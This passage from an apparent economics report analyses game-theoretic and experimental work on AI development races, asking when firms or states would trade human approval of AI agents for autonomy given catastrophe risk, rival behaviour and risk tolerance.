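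Roussel's model has four possible outcomes. At σ = 0.2, two equal states both race if C is below 0.76, which the preprint calls Preemption. Between 0.76 and 2.16, each does best by matching the other (Trust). Above 2.16, each pauses whatever the other does (Safe Harmony). At σ = 0.1, where racing brings a larger edge, Trust covers values of C from 1.59 to 8.86.

The fourth outcome, Subversion, requires unequal states. Suppose the leader has a 90% chance of winning when both behave alike, C is 1 and x is 2. The trailing state needs a multiplier of only 1.5 to switch first, because it has little to lose and most of the prize to gain. Since x is higher than that, it races. The leader would need a multiplier of 4.53 to follow, so it stays restrained. Its chance of winning falls to 82%, but it still does better than if it took on a 15% risk in a contest it would probably win anyway.

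### When no edge is enough

An actor certain to win by switching first would get 0.85 − 0.15C on average. At C = 2.33 this is 0.5, the same as it could expect if both stayed restrained. At any higher C, no productivity gain would justify switching first. This threshold rises to 9 if a racing winner causes a catastrophe 5% of the time instead of 15%, and to 49 if it does so 1% of the time.

In this model, a large enough edge for the rival always makes the other actor follow. If the edge is overwhelming, the rival is certain to win, and the danger is 15% whether or not the other actor follows. Following then adds no risk and restores an even chance of winning. Even an actor that thinks a catastrophe would be a hundred times as bad as a win is good would follow once the rival's edge reached a multiplier of about 37.

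Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that median forecasts of human extinction from AI are around 5%, but they choose 15% to cover other catastrophes too, such as a permanent loss of control. They cite surveys in which 38% to 51% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to disasters on this scale. Those answers are about the danger of AI in general, whereas the model requires an estimate of the additional danger from racing instead of pausing, which could be smaller.

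An actor that keeps human approval also differs from a state that pauses, because it continues to build and use AI and may still cause a catastrophe. It has less reason to keep approval if approval does little to reduce that risk. Suppose a restrained winner causes a catastrophe 5% of the time and an autonomous one 15%. At C = 1, the multiplier needed to switch first falls from 2.5 to 1.73, and the multiplier needed to follow falls from 1.71 to 1.47. No edge is large enough to justify switching first once C reaches a threshold, which is now 3.75.

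The value of C also depends on who is deciding. A firm that cares only about its profits cannot lose more than all of them, so if a rival's victory would leave it with nothing, a catastrophe is no worse for it than losing, and C is 0. Such a firm would switch first at a multiplier of 1.43, and only a failure probability of 50% or more would keep it from switching however large its edge. C is higher for a state that counts its citizens' lives, or a firm whose managers do, so a lower failure probability is enough to rule out switching at any edge.

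More competitors lower the threshold here too. When C = 1 and five equal actors are all restrained, one needs a multiplier of 1.6 to switch first, compared with 2.5 when there are two. Each of the five starts with only a fifth of the prize, so it has less to lose from a catastrophe and more to win from the others. No edge is large enough once C reaches 4.33. This agrees with Armstrong's finding about extra teams, and Roussel and colleagues expected the same result if their model were extended beyond two states.

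### Who sets off the catastrophe

The calculations so far assume that only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. That fits a race in which one system becomes powerful and all others cease to matter. But an autonomous agent can do serious damage while its owner is losing, and Roussel and colleagues note that a state that has lost the race might go on to build its own superintelligence. The table compares three assumptions. In each case, an actor that has switched to autonomous agents has a 15% risk of failure, and only one of two equal actors can win the prize.

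| Whose AI can cause the catastrophe | First at C = 0 | First at C = 1 | Follow at C = 0 | Follow at C = 1 | No edge suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner's | 1.43 | 2.50 | 1.35 | 1.71 | First: C of 2.33 or more. Follow: never |
| That of any actor that has switched; failures are independent | 1.43 | 3.25 | 1.35 | 2.64 | First: C of 2.33 or more. Follow: C of 2.83 or more |
| That of any actor that has switched; all fail together | 1.43 | 3.25 | Any edge | Any edge | First: C of 2.33 or more. Follow: never |

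If losers' agents can also cause a catastrophe and their failures are independent, a follower adds a second source of danger. Staying restrained is then worthwhile even after a rival has switched, provided C is at least 2.83. If all actors use the same model and it fails everywhere at once, following a rival adds no further danger, so any edge is enough to justify it. In the earlier case, where a failure harmed only the firm responsible and the other firm received the forfeited prize, simultaneous failures instead made following less attractive.

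Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, also find that firms are more likely to rush deployment when their technologies are correlated. But they find that firms may also wait to learn from their rivals' experiments, and when enough firms do this, fewer deploy than would maximise their joint profits. In Roussel's model, the two states choose once and simultaneously, so neither can learn from the other's experience. For ordinary agent failures, which a firm can observe and survive, the chance to learn could raise the edge needed to switch first. It would be worth much less if the first failure were a catastrophe.

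### What a month's delay is worth

Gan measures a competitor's edge in time. In his model, three laboratories compete in a difference-form contest over arrival dates. Each month of lead multiplies a laboratory's odds against a rival by about 1.08, so a year's lead multiplies them by 2.5.

The race starts with an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with one that surpasses human experts in every scientific field. A laboratory that puts less computing power into this research gives safety knowledge more time to accumulate, but also spends longer with dangerous systems. A catastrophe at any of the three laboratories destroys what they all stand to gain.

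Gan asks how much an extra month must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts the delay. He measures danger as cumulative hazard, the sum of the monthly rates at which a catastrophe could occur. The condition for a racing laboratory has three parts:

- The month costs it 0.25% of its expected payoff because rewards arrive later.
- Falling a month behind its rivals costs it another 2.5%, through lower odds of winning the prize.
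- The laboratory counts only its own third of the hazard that its research adds for the industry, so the reduction has to be three times as large as these costs.

The total is 3 × 2.75%, or about 8.3%. Under a common rule for all three laboratories, none falls behind and the whole reduction in hazard counts, so 0.25% is enough. If the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a racing laboratory would accept a month's delay only if it cut that chance to about 73%. Under the common rule, a cut of less than a tenth of a percentage point would justify the delay.

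In Gan's main scenario, the probability of a catastrophe is 75% under racing, compared with 6% under a common rule. Removing the reward for arriving first, while each laboratory still ignores most of the shared hazard, lowers the probability to 12%, so the contest accounts for 91% of the gap. If each laboratory first has to count all the hazard it creates, the probability falls to 33%, and the contest accounts for only the remaining 39% of the gap. The contest's share depends on the order because ignoring the hazard amplifies the effect of the reward. A laboratory that counts a third of the hazard gives three times as much weight, relative to the hazard, to every reward for speed, including the reward for arriving first. Averaged over the two orders, the contest accounts for 65% of the gap.

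In Gan's model, if one laboratory slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut the share of computing power they spend on capability research from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%. This is only about 27% of the reduction that the rule would achieve if it bound every laboratory. Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026 and that leaves each company free to choose its speed. In the model, forcing every laboratory to spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe only to 54%, because the laboratories respond by racing harder.

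Most of these numbers rest on assumptions. The 75% chance of catastrophe, the three companies and the 18 months that full-speed development takes come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumes that the prize is half of the industry's final value and that racing laboratories put half their computing power into capability research. He then calculates how strongly the contest must reward speed to make them do so. The model therefore cannot test whether the contest drives the race, because Gan sets the contest's strength to account for whatever capability research the other motives don't explain.

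The estimate of the contest's role also depends on how likely full-speed development is to cause a catastrophe. If the probability is 25%, the contest explains 44% of the gap on average instead of 65%. If it is below about 12%, no reward for speed reproduces the assumed behaviour. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers with median estimates of 5% to 10%, but argues that the probability for a rapid takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

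### From odds to months

The odds multipliers from Roussel's model can be converted into months of lead using Gan's contest model. The conversion is only illustrative, because the models differ in the number of competitors, the chance of catastrophe and what a loser keeps. The last column of the table shows how much faster than its rival a laboratory would have to work, throughout a stretch that takes the rival 18 months, to gain the lead in Gan's main scenario. These figures are calculated from Gan's equation for progress.

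| Decision | Odds multiplier | Lead in Gan's main scenario | Lead if full-speed development is 25% likely to end in catastrophe | Extra research speed in the main scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow, C = 0 | 1.35 | 4 months | 31 months | 47% |
| Switch first, C = 0 | 1.43 | 5 months | 37 months | 59% |
| Follow, C = 1 | 1.71 | 7 months | 55 months | 109% |
| Switch first, C = 1 | 2.50 | 12 months | 94 months | 361% |

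At C = 1, switching would be worthwhile only if autonomous agents let the first laboratory finish in less than six months what takes its rival 18. A laboratory that valued a catastrophe the same as losing would need to finish in about 13 months.

In the scenario with a 25% chance of catastrophe, none of the required leads is possible, because a laboratory cannot finish 31 months ahead of a rival that takes 18. The leads are so long because Gan needs a weaker reward for speed to explain the same race when development is less dangerous, and a year's lead then multiplies the odds by only about 1.12. The months in the table are therefore very uncertain, even if the odds multipliers are right. Anyone who wanted to use them would first need evidence of how much a lead over rival laboratories improves the odds.

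### When competitors can respond

In Roussel's and Gan's models, each competitor chooses once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms can change speed at any time and see each other's progress. A safety threshold, such as the state of research on controlling AI, advances at a steady pace. When the more advanced firm's AI is ahead of the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

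A firm's own progress at full speed raises its profits at rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at rate β. Let v be the pace of safety as a fraction of the fastest possible development. If both firms slow down to that pace, each gives up profit growth of (1 − v)(α − β). A firm that slows alone gives up (1 − v)α, since its rival's progress continues to hurt it. Fudenberg and Koh compare these two amounts with the hazard of racing, which they express as a single constant rate:

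- Below (1 − v)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium, and the firms cannot keep pace with safety permanently.
- Between the two amounts, both racing and mutual restraint are equilibria.
- Above (1 − v)α, mutual restraint is an equilibrium and unconditional racing is not.

Suppose racing for a year raises a firm's own profits by 10% and lowers its rival's by 5%, and safety advances at half the maximum speed of development. The middle range then runs from a 2.5% to a 5% chance of disaster per year. This range resembles Trust in Roussel's model and is wider when a rival's progress does more damage. Within it, a competitor cannot work out its best response without knowing what its rival will do, even if it knows its own productivity and the danger.

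Faster safety research, greater patience and openness about what firms have already built all favour restraint. If a firm can keep an advance secret for a while, it gains a larger lead before its rival can respond, and a long enough delay can make restraint impossible to sustain. This is consistent with Armstrong's finding that information is dangerous, because the two models concern different information. Armstrong's teams learn how strong their rivals are before making a single choice, so they know when a gamble is worthwhile, whereas the firms in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* learn what their rivals are doing and can retaliate. For Alder, a log showing whether Birch still requires approvals could support restraint, while a report that Birch's program is almost as good as Alder's could undermine it.

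According to Fudenberg and Koh, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, a 2024 paper by Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, studies how incomplete information about unequal capabilities affects investment in safety. Like Armstrong's model, it concerns what competitors know about each other's strength.

A firm may be unable to resume work once it has stopped. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies this case, assuming that the danger comes from advancing the technology and ends when both firms stop. Each firm compares the percentage by which further progress would raise its profits with the chance of disaster along the way. If another month would raise profits by 2% and carry a 3% chance of disaster, a firm prefers to stop, provided its rival stops too. When each firm can see immediately that the other has stopped, the race ends at a predictable point. If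 firms learn this too slowly, both may continue until disaster strikes, and the outcome also depends on their beliefs about each other.

### How resources and rewards change the race

A competitor that switches may also free people and computing power for other work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace people in most intellectual work. In the model, firms race when the market is larger than a critical size, even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether it makes AGI more or less dangerous depends on whether the market is above or below that size.

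Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that dividing a fixed total of resources among more firms shifts spending towards speed and raises the probability that AGI, once it arrives, causes a disaster. In Gan's model, each added laboratory brings its own computing power. If the industry's total hazard at a given speed stays the same, the reduction in hazard needed to justify a month's delay rises from 5% with two laboratories to 8.3% with three and 10.6% with four. If each new laboratory instead adds its own hazard, research at each one can slow down, but the total danger still rises in all the cases he calculates. More competitors therefore increase the danger in most of the models, but do not always make each competitor less careful.

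*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose either a baseline strategy or an accelerated one that puts less effort into limiting risk. When the benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk of acceleration, the countries are more likely to accelerate. When the risk is larger, they may still accelerate, but cooperation becomes more stable. Outcomes follow the same order in Roussel's model as C rises. The productivity gain from acceleration enters only through the probability of being first, so obtaining a switching threshold would require specifying that gain separately.

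### Whether one competitor wins

Abraham and colleagues assume that exactly one country develops AGI, and Roussel's race also ends with a single winner. Writers in Lawfare argue instead that military AI capabilities keep accumulating without a finish line, and that rivals quickly copy or reverse-engineer each other's advances. They also see few of the network effects that would let the first firm keep its market.

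If they are right, the winner's advantage W is well below 1. At W = 0.5, an actor with C = 0 needs a multiplier of 2.5 to switch first and 1.71 to follow, the same as at C = 1 when the winner takes everything. Once C reaches 0.67, no edge is large enough for the actor to switch first. Leaks also shorten leads. In the extreme case Gan considers, all laboratories publish their capabilities findings immediately, so none can get ahead. Each one's research still adds to a hazard that they all bear in full, so they voluntarily slow to the pace of the common rule. He adds that real publication comes with delays and that laboratories keep some research private, so part of the contest remains.

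A race without a finish line is less safe in some respects. The loser continues to run its own agents, so it is less plausible that only the winner can cause a catastrophe, and the danger can accumulate for as long as the competition lasts. A single winner is more realistic in a contest for an individual contract, such as the one with Alder and Birch's large customer, but a failure that harms everyone is harder to imagine there. The two premises fit together best in the case Armstrong had in mind, where the first AI of a certain kind is powerful enough to decide everything.

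### Whether competitors agree on the danger

Roussel's states share one value of C, and Abraham's countries have the same view of the risks and benefits. Real competitors disagree about both. Suppose two equal actors both know that switching doubles the odds (x = 2), with the risk still at 15% and W still at 1. An actor that puts C below 0.67 switches whatever its rival does. One that puts C between 0.67 and 1.83 switches only if its rival does, and one that puts it above 1.83 stays restrained even if its rival switches.

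If one actor believes that C is 0.5 and the other believes that it is 1.5, the first switches and the second follows. Both could have stayed restrained if both had believed that C was 1.5. A single competitor that takes the danger lightly can therefore start a race among others that take it seriously. If the second actor believed that C was 3, it would stay restrained and accept a one-in-three chance of winning.

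Actors may also disagree about the 15%, with similar results. If an actor believes that its own agents would cause a catastrophe only 5% of the time, it needs a multiplier of just 1.25 to switch first at C = 1. Its rival has no say in that judgement but bears half the consequences. Roussel and colleagues cite opinion polls, expert statements and new government institutes as signs that the perceived cost of losing control is rising. In their model, this rise helps only if it happens on both sides. If only one side becomes more cautious, it will probably keep its restraint while the other races.

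## How risk tolerance and falling behind change the answer

A restrained competitor's threshold for switching also depends on how much it minds a large loss and on its position in the race. It must also consider its rival's attitude to risk, because a bolder rival is more likely to switch. Thresholds and worked figures without a named source are this report's own calculations.

### Ruin as a third outcome

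In the simplest contest, risk tolerance has no effect on the decision. Suppose Alder can only win the customer or lose it, both firms' outputs are fixed, and errors only reduce output. A cautious manager and a risk-seeking one both prefer winning to losing, so both choose the way of working that gives the better chance of winning. Their attitudes to risk matter only when there are more than two possible outcomes, such as winning, losing and going bankrupt.

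Suppose switching brings a 5% chance of ruin, perhaps because an agent might publish every customer's accounts. Give winning a value of 1, losing a value of 0 and ruin a value of −R. If Alder and Birch are level and Birch keeps its approvals, Alder gains by switching if

0.95 × x/(1 + x) − 0.05R > 0.5,

where x is the odds multiplier. Solving for x gives

x > (10 + R)/(9 − R).

A choice between gambles reveals an actor's R. An actor otherwise certain to lose would accept a gamble between victory and ruin as long as the chance of ruin was below 1/(1 + R).

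| R | Highest chance of ruin the actor accepts to avoid certain defeat | Multiplier needed to switch first | Premium at r = 1 | Premium at r = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any | 1.11 | 11% | 2% |
| 1 | 50% | 1.38 | 38% | 7% |
| 3 | 25% | 2.17 | 117% | 17% |
| 9 | 10% | None suffices | None suffices | None suffices |

R reflects both the size of the loss and how much the actor minds it. Suppose Alder has capital of 100, the customer is worth another 100, and ruin would leave Alder with 10. For a risk-neutral firm, ruin costs 90 and winning gains 100, so R is 0.9 and the threshold premium at r = 1 is 35%. A risk-averse firm might value money by its logarithm, so that every doubling of its wealth is worth the same. For that firm, falling from 100 to 10 matters 3.3 times as much as rising from 100 to 200, so R is 3.3 and the threshold premium is 135%.

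A start-up that will close anyway if it loses the customer has an R of 0, because ruin leaves it no worse off than defeat. It would switch at a premium of 11% even if its founders disliked risk as much as Alder's managers do. An outsider who saw only the decision might think the founders liked risk, when the real reason was the start-up's lack of money.

### Bills, effort and limited liability

Errors can also be costly without being ruinous. Suppose switching is certain to add 20 to Alder's expenses in a contest for a prize of 100. A risk-neutral firm needs a multiplier of 2.33 to justify switching. A firm that values money by its logarithm needs almost the same multiplier, 2.36, if it has capital of 100. If it has only 25, it needs 3.83, because losing the customer and paying the extra 20 would leave it with 5.

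Risk aversion has the opposite effect, and can make a firm more willing to switch, if a losing firm goes bankrupt whatever it owes. The bill then matters only to a winner, who keeps 80 of the 100. With no capital of its own, a risk-neutral firm would need a premium of 67% at r = 1. A risk-averse firm that values money by its square root would need only 27%, because the difference between nothing and 80 matters much more to it than the difference between 80 and 100.

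The same reversal occurs when firms choose how much to spend on winning. In *Risk Aversion in Contests*, Skaperdas and Gan (1995) find that the more risk-averse contestant always has the better chance of winning under limited liability, where losers do not bear the full cost of what they spent. Suppose two firms compete for a prize of 100 at r = 1, and only the winner pays for its effort. If one firm is risk-neutral and the other is risk-averse, valuing money by its square root, the risk-averse firm spends 47 against its rival's 36 and wins 56% of the time.

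Without limited liability, Skaperdas and Gan find that risk aversion has no single effect. If the contestants share the prize according to effort, their risk aversion does not affect the outcome, because each one's share is certain once both have chosen their effort. Autonomous agents would add risk to such a contest if their errors were unpredictable.

*Contests as Selection Mechanisms*, by March and Sahm, explains why risk aversion can either raise or lower effort. Effort is a stake in a gamble, so a risk-averse contestant has a reason to spend less, which the paper calls the gambling effect. But effort also makes losing less likely, which is a reason to spend more, called the self-protection effect. The gambling effect is stronger unless the contestant is already well ahead. A risk-averse favourite may therefore put in more effort than a risk-neutral one, while a risk-averse outsider puts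 in less.

In March and Sahm's model, ability multiplies the effect of effort, much as autonomous agents multiply the effect of a firm's work. A less able but bolder contestant can become the likelier winner if the prize is large and the two differ more in risk aversion than in ability. Boldness might therefore make up for keeping approvals. Suppose Birch's agents make its work twice as effective as Alder's, but Birch is four times as risk-averse. By the model's formula, Alder becomes the likelier winner only when the prize is so large that Birch would trade a 50% chance of winning it for a guaranteed 16% of its value. Alder would require 37%.

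March and Sahm also tested the model in a laboratory. Players received 600 points in each of 30 rounds and could spend them on a lottery for a prize of 200 points, which rose to 1,000 for the last ten rounds. In one version, one player's effort counted twice as much as the other's. Each player also received an indication of the opponent's risk aversion. As predicted, greater risk aversion improved a player's chance of winning only when that chance was already high. But less able players who were also less risk-averse were never more likely to win than their opponents, even with the larger prize. This suggests that a firm's tolerance for risk may not offset a rival's large productivity advantage.

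A related attitude is prudence, which makes an extra risk more unwelcome to an actor that is already badly off. A prudent firm would rather face an uncertain repair bill after winning a customer than after losing one. *Optimality of Winner-Take-All Contests* (Liu and Treich, 2021) restates two results from Treich (2010). Identical contestants who are both risk-averse and prudent exert less effort than risk-neutral ones, and they exert even less if the value of the prize is uncertain. If agents' errors make a customer's value harder to predict, such firms would compete less hard for that customer.

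Liu and Treich also find that these contestants try harder for a shared prize than in a winner-take-all lottery. The students in Cason and colleagues' experiment tried harder in the lottery, perhaps because the pleasure of winning outweighed their dislike of risk.

### Facing a bolder rival

How much Birch's risk tolerance matters to Alder depends on who is harmed when agents fail. If errors harm only the firm that makes them, Alder needs the same premium whether or not Birch has switched, so it can ignore Birch's risk tolerance. A private risk of ruin changes this only slightly. At R = 1, if nobody receives the prize when the winner is ruined, the multiplier Alder needs falls from 1.38 to 1.35 once Birch has switched.

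Birch's character matters much more when one firm's failure harms both. We return to the model by Roussel and colleagues in which only the winner's AI can cause a catastrophe. A winner that has switched causes one 15% of the time, and C is the harm from a catastrophe relative to the value of a safe win. The table gives one actor's expected payoff when the two actors are equal, C = 3, the odds multiplier is 3, and the loser gets nothing.

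| Rival's choice | Stay restrained | Switch | Gain from switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays restrained | 0.500 | 0.300 | −0.200 |
| Switches | −0.088 | −0.025 | 0.063 |

An actor that does not know what its rival will do must weigh the possible loss of 0.200 against the possible gain of 0.063, so switching is worthwhile only if the rival is at least 76% likely to switch. At C = 1 and a multiplier of 2, the possible loss is 0.033 and the possible gain is 0.042, so the rival need only be 44% likely to switch. The next table gives this break-even chance for other values.

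| Odds multiplier | C = 1 | C = 2 | C = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% | Never switch | Never switch |
| 3 | Always switch | 47% | 76% |
| 5 | Always switch | 17% | 48% |

Roussel and colleagues assume that C is known and suggest extending their model to cover differing beliefs about it. Suppose the multiplier is 3, and each actor knows its own C but thinks its rival's is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 4. An actor with C below 1.22 switches whatever its rival does, and 31% of possible rivals are in that range. A 31% chance of facing such a rival makes actors with C up to 1.66 switch too, which raises the proportion to 42%. This leads actors who are even more cautious to switch, and the process ends with 57% of actors switching.

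Nearly half of those who switch would have stayed restrained if they had been sure their rival would too. If the highest possible value of C is 3 instead of 4, the process continues until everyone switches. A few bold competitors can therefore have a large effect even if most races do not include one, because the others cannot tell whom they are facing. Evidence that a rival fears a catastrophe could stop this process if the rival could not easily fake it.

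In other contests, a firm has reason to wait if its rival is likely to switch. In the earlier case where both firms' agents fail together, the chance of failure is 10%, and a firm that keeps its approvals gets the customer if its rival's agents fail. With a multiplier of 1.4, Alder gains 2.5 points out of 100 by switching if Birch keeps its approvals, but loses 2.5 points if Birch has switched, so Alder should switch only if Birch is less than 50% likely to do so.

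### Gambling from behind

A competitor that is losing may take risks even if it has no preference for risk. Suppose the customer chooses the firm that performs better, and each firm's performance is its average output plus luck. Birch's average is 100. While Alder keeps its approvals, the difference in the firms' luck is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 points. Autonomous agents raise the standard deviation to 15 because they make Alder's results less predictable, for instance when copies of the same agent make the same mistakes.

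| Alder's average with approvals | Chance of winning with approvals | Chance if Alder switches and its average stays the same | Chance if its average falls by 3 | Threshold premium |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 15.9% | 25.2% | 19.3% | −5.6% |
| 100 | 50.0% | 50.0% | 42.1% | 0% |
| 110 | 84.1% | 74.8% | 68.0% | 4.5% |

If Alder is one standard deviation behind, switching to less predictable agents gives it at least as good a chance of winning as long as its average output falls by no more than 5.6%. If it is one standard deviation ahead, its average output must rise by at least 4.5% to make up for the added unpredictability. These thresholds ignore any other harm from errors. They don't reflect differences in risk tolerance, because Alder is trying to maximize its chance of winning in every row.

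Jacober and Santos-Pinto, in *Less Risk, More Effort*, trace the idea to a 1986 paper by Bronars, who found that trailing players tend to choose high risk to catch up and leaders choose low risk to protect their position. They also describe a 2002 model by Hvide in which evenly matched players choose high risk because it makes the outcome depend more on luck and less on effort, so both can work less without changing their chances. In such a contest, two firms might both drop approvals partly because it makes the competition less demanding.

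Jacober and Santos-Pinto then add overconfidence. Their players are equally able, but each believes it is better than the other. A player that thinks it is far ahead chooses low risk, since luck could only spoil its lead, but one that thinks it is slightly ahead still chooses high risk. A firm may therefore keep its approvals because it greatly overestimates its lead. The result comes from a theoretical model that assumes normally distributed luck and a particular cost of effort.

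With more competitors, even a firm that isn't behind can gain from variability. If five equally matched firms compete for one customer and one of them increases the standard deviation of its luck by half, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 27%. An average performance seldom wins against four rivals, so the firm gains more from an occasional excellent result than it loses from a terrible one. *Choosing Your Own Luck* (Kim, Krishna and Ryvkin, 2023) cites theory and an experiment in which more unequal prizes led contestants to produce more widely dispersed output. In the paper's own model, identical contestants choose how variable their output is, and giving the whole prize to the best performer draws the most effort.

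If firms share the prize in proportion to output, variable output lowers a firm's average share. Suppose Alder and Birch each produce 1 unit and split the prize equally. If Alder instead produces 1.5 units half the time and 0.5 the other half, its share is 60% or 33%, which averages 46.7%. The bad result lowers its share more than the good one raises it, because each further unit of output adds less to its share. To break even, Alder would need average output about 12% higher. Variability also hurts a firm that is behind. A firm with half its rival's output would need an average 8% higher to make up for swings of 0.25 units either way.

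A winner-take-all lottery with r = 1 gives the same results, since the chances of winning equal the shares. A more decisive contest, with a higher r, favours risk-taking. If Alder produces 0.8 units to Birch's 1, a method equally likely to raise or lower Alder's output by 0.3 reduces its average chance of winning from 44% to 43% at r = 1, but increases it from 25% to 32% at r = 5. Falling behind therefore encourages risky methods mainly when a narrow lead decides the result.

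A competitor's position also affects how much it has to lose. The next table again assumes a 5% chance of ruin and shows the odds multiplier a firm needs to switch first, for different chances of winning while both firms keep approvals.

| R | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.07 | 1.11 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.43 | 1.38 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 2.33 | 2.17 | None suffices |

The favourite always needs the largest edge to justify switching, because switching endangers a prize it would probably have won. The outsider needs the smallest edge if ruin is no worse than losing. If ruin is much worse, the outsider needs a larger edge than a firm with an even chance, because raising a small chance of winning by half adds few percentage points. An outsider with a healthy business to protect may therefore be more careful than a firm with an even chance, unless its method also makes its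 output more variable.

### An experiment on falling behind

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han tested how people behave in such a race. They recruited participants online and paired them as rival companies. In each round, choosing safe development moved a player one step, while choosing unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each one, so players never knew when it would finish.

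The player with more steps at the end won 100 units of experimental money, worth £2, and tied players split it. Only winners and tied players could then suffer a setback, which wiped out their earnings from the race. The probability of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had been unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. At a maximum of 60%, a winner who had been unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of losing those earnings.

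Fernández Domingos and Han calculate what players would earn over an average race of nine rounds if they never changed strategy. A safe player receives 59 units against a safe rival but only 5.4 against an unsafe one. Unsafe development earns more than safe development against a safe rival if the maximum risk is below about 51%, and against an unsafe rival if it is below about 92%. In the 60% and 90% versions, a player therefore earns more by matching its rival, if both have to choose one method for the whole race.

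The calculation changes if players can react to each other. A player who is unsafe once and safe afterwards beats an always-safe rival by half a step, with little risk of a setback. At a maximum risk of 90%, the best of the four strategies compared is to start safe and then copy the rival's last move. Against an unsafe rival, a player using this strategy stays half a step behind to the end, and in that position it keeps its round payments and cannot suffer a setback.

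The researchers preregistered two main predictions. They expected unsafe development to be less common at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's choices among six gambles, made before the race, to predict how often they chose unsafe development. The data supported neither prediction. The researchers added the version with a 10% maximum risk later. Their regressions cover 338 participants in 172 pairs and 2,888 decisions from the second round onwards.

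| Maximum risk | Participants in the regressions | Average share of unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The difference between the 10% version and the other two is barely statistically significant. However, the researchers ran the versions at different times and with different mixes of people. South Africans made up 69% of the participants in the 10% version and 23% in the 60% version, so risk may not explain the whole difference. One figure caption in the paper also describes the opposite pattern, with unsafe choices more common at the higher risks.

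Risk tolerance may still affect real competitors, even though the prediction about gambles failed. For a player who is behind, losing and suffering a setback are almost equally bad, so the game has little that corresponds to ruin. Risk tolerance should matter more for tied players, who can secure half the prize by staying safe, but even they had only a few pounds at stake. The experiment did not include the kind of choice faced by a firm that could lose its whole business.

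Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns, which they had not registered in advance. The clearest was that players were more likely to make an unsafe choice after their rival had made one. The odds were about 2.4 times as high as after a safe choice by the rival, in a regression that also included the player's own last move and position. People who made an unsafe choice in the first round also tended to make unsafe choices later.

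The size of the first effect depends on the statistical method. In a regression comparing players who had just been safe, the odds of an unsafe move were about 1.9 times as high if the rival had just been unsafe. The researchers had registered a type of analysis that lets each pair have its own general tendency to be unsafe. In that analysis, the odds were only about 1.3 times as high, and the result narrowly missed significance (p = 0.057). Some of the apparent copying may therefore come from differences between pairs. The researchers caution that the associations do not isolate the effect of one round's move on the next.

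The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker still. When both players had been safe in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by 26% in one regression (p = 0.048). When the player's first-round choice was left out of that regression, the reduction was 21% and not significant (p = 0.113). After both players had been unsafe, the odds were instead about 23% higher for each step of lead. At most, the results suggest that players who have so far been careful are more likely to make an unsafe choice when they fall behind.

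The rules also favour risk-taking from behind. Unsafe moves earned a trailing player more in every round and exposed it to a setback only if it caught up. It could therefore have chosen them simply to earn more, without any fear of losing. A real firm that is behind has a reason for caution that these players lacked, because its agents can cause an accident before it catches up.

The experiment cannot locate the switching threshold either. Researchers would have to vary the 50% speed advantage to see when players change their behaviour.

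Fernández Domingos and Han also model a population whose members imitate successful strategies. *Humans Are More Diverse* reports that, with strong imitation, the model predicts unsafe choices 99%, 98% and 2% of the time at the three levels of risk, while people chose unsafe development between 56% and 64% of the time. The model fits much better when its members hardly respond to differences in earnings and often try strategies at random. Actual competitors may likewise switch well below the calculated threshold or hold back well above it.

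*Humans Are More Diverse* repeats the race with language models as players. Over the first five rounds, the models' average share of unsafe choices ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56% for people. Individual people varied across almost the whole range, whereas each model's choices mostly stayed within a narrow band. If competitors let AI systems make these choices, a rival's risk tolerance could depend on which model it uses. But when the researchers tested one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on its understanding of the game, it recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time and worked out the next state of the race correctly only 22% of the time. A model's unsafe moves may therefore reflect confusion about the race as much as a willingness to take risks.

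## What measured productivity gains imply

The switching threshold is based on a comparison of autonomous agents with supervised ones, but most productivity studies compare people who use AI with people who do not. In the invented example at the start, a typical study would measure the 80% gain over a team without AI but not the 20% autonomy premium.

Few studies vary the amount of supervision. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes most work on overseeing AI as either conceptual or limited to controlled studies of mostly artificial checking tasks. The break-even costs, implied premiums and worked examples in this section are this report's own calculations.

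### Autonomous against supervised agents

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) is the largest study that separates the two kinds of agent. It combines public activity on GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tool. It covers more than 100,000 developers and three generations of tools. Autocomplete suggests code as the developer types. Synchronous agents edit code while the developer watches and approves the changes. Asynchronous agents take a task, work on it alone and return a finished pull request.

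For the first two generations, the researchers matched each adopter with a developer who had been similarly active one year earlier, before AI tools were so widespread, and compared how their output changed. For asynchronous agents, they counted the work that the agents themselves submitted. They measured all effects 21 to 30 weeks after adoption, as percentages of the developer's output before adoption.

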